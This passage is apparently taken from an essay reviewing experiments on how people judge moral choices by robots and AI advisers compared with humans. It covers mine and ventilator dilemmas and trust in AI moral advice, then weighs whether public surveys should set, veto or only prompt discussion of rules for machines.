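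Chen and Xie used a language model to sort participants' written reasons into themes. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of the answers about the robot, 12.4% of those about the programmed robot and 5.6% of those about the engineers. If delegation were the whole explanation, the objection should have been most common in the engineers' version, where people least wanted the sacrifice, but it was least common there. The distinction between killing and letting die came up in 14.2% of answers about the repairman and 12.0% of those about the engineers, but in only 7.2% for each robot. People seem to have thought of the engineers, like the repairman, as potential killers. Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory, and nobody has tested institutionalisation directly.

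Familiarity with AI, whether measured by knowledge, use or training, made no detectable difference to the answers. The story didn't say how the engineers had programmed the robot. Participants may have imagined someone typing in an instruction to kill one miner, whereas engineers now train many AI systems on data instead of writing a rule for each situation. People might judge that approach less strictly. All participants were American, so the effect may not appear elsewhere.

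### Where people want the machine to choose differently

In some dilemmas, people seem to want different choices from AI and from humans. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), whose findings Chen and Xie summarise, studied the allocation of scarce resources. A hospital with one ventilator, for instance, could give it to the patient most likely to survive or draw lots among everyone who needs it. People more often thought that fairness should come before the greatest total benefit when an AI was deciding than when a human was. Kneer and Viehoff did not expect such a difference in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most people favour saving the larger number.

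Chen and Xie also cite an experiment by Chu and Liu (2023) with the opposite result. When the one death was the means of saving the others, more people thought a robot should make the sacrifice than thought a human should. So a designer can't simply make the norms for humans a little more consequentialist for machines, because the mine and the hospital would need opposite adjustments.

Matching these preferences exactly would also make a patient's treatment depend on whether an AI or a doctor was on duty. An AI might draw lots for ventilators while a doctor on the next ward chose the patient with the best chance of survival. People who gave those answers about two separate stories might not accept both rules in one hospital.

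### Agreement is not trust

People may not trust a machine even if it gives the answers they prefer. Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies in which 2,604 people in the UK read moral advice from human or AI advisers. Some advisers gave consequentialist advice, appealing to the greater good, while others said killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. In the first two studies, participants trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice.

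Participants also trusted consequentialist advisers less when the dilemma required killing someone as a means, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. Part of the reason was disagreement with the advice, since slightly more participants opposed such killings than supported them. But a gap in trust remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice. In the second study, this gap was larger for human advisers than for AI. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice were more likely to expect to disagree with it next time.

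The last study asked whether a man should kill one random colleague to stop a bomber from killing five others. The 377 participants also saw a version with a woman in his place, and one in which about 1,000 people would die. One adviser always said yes, one always said no, and one said no except when 1,000 lives were at stake. Participants trusted the adviser who always said no most, though they agreed about as much with the one who made an exception. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always said yes as the most likely to be an AI, which suggests that people expected AI to be consequentialist.

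This is a problem for the argument that matching public judgments will make people accept machines. Myers and Everett add that developers may have to choose between building an adviser that people trust and one that deserves trust. If people trust an AI that advises against every sacrifice, a company has an incentive to build one that does so even when consequentialist advice would be better. However, participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after reading invented advice, and nobody had to act on it.

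### Between obeying the polls and ignoring them

Few researchers think that cars or chatbots should simply follow survey results. That position needs stronger assumptions than the others. Vignettes would have to reveal stable, informed preferences about rules, from the right people, with the right target in mind, and there would have to be a fair way to combine the answers.

Polls could provide evidence of whether the public would accept a rule. Designers or lawmakers would choose the rule on other grounds and use surveys to estimate how many people would refuse to ride, protest or call for a ban. The vignettes would then have to predict what groups do when a real machine causes harm, but not what any one person will do or which answer is right. In the experiments with mice and meals, however, stated answers differed from the actual rates by 11 to 24 points, while the gap between Chen and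 Xie's robot and their engineers was only 13 points. Surveys might help predict a huge public backlash, but they couldn't reliably show which of two rules with similar support would be more acceptable.

A veto would let the public reject rules but not write them. If regulators barred any rule that at least three-quarters of people condemned, small survey errors would matter only near that threshold. A rule that cars should favour women would probably fail, since almost everyone chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it. A rule favouring the young is harder to call, because about 80% chose equal treatment on age but slider responses favoured unequal treatment. In the mine case, 65.3% wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice and 34.7% did not, so neither option would be barred and the designers would still have to decide.

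If public judgments were used to veto rules for AI, vignettes would only need to predict strong, lasting opposition, which seems a more realistic expectation. But a hostile majority could veto a rule that protects a minority, so the limit engineers would need to put on polls in a prejudiced society would have to apply to vetoes too.

Surveys could instead start a public discussion, as the Moral Machine team hoped theirs would. The vignettes then wouldn't have to predict behaviour or measure settled opinions, since the discussion is supposed to change people's minds, but they would have to cover the questions that real machines will raise. A city council could debate whether a car should spare an athlete or an executive without discussing how closely cars should pass cyclists.

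Discussion doesn't remove the need for a decision, either. If a citizens' panel heard the evidence, talked for a week and still split 55 to 45, someone would have to decide whether the majority should get its way, and they couldn't answer that question from the vignettes.
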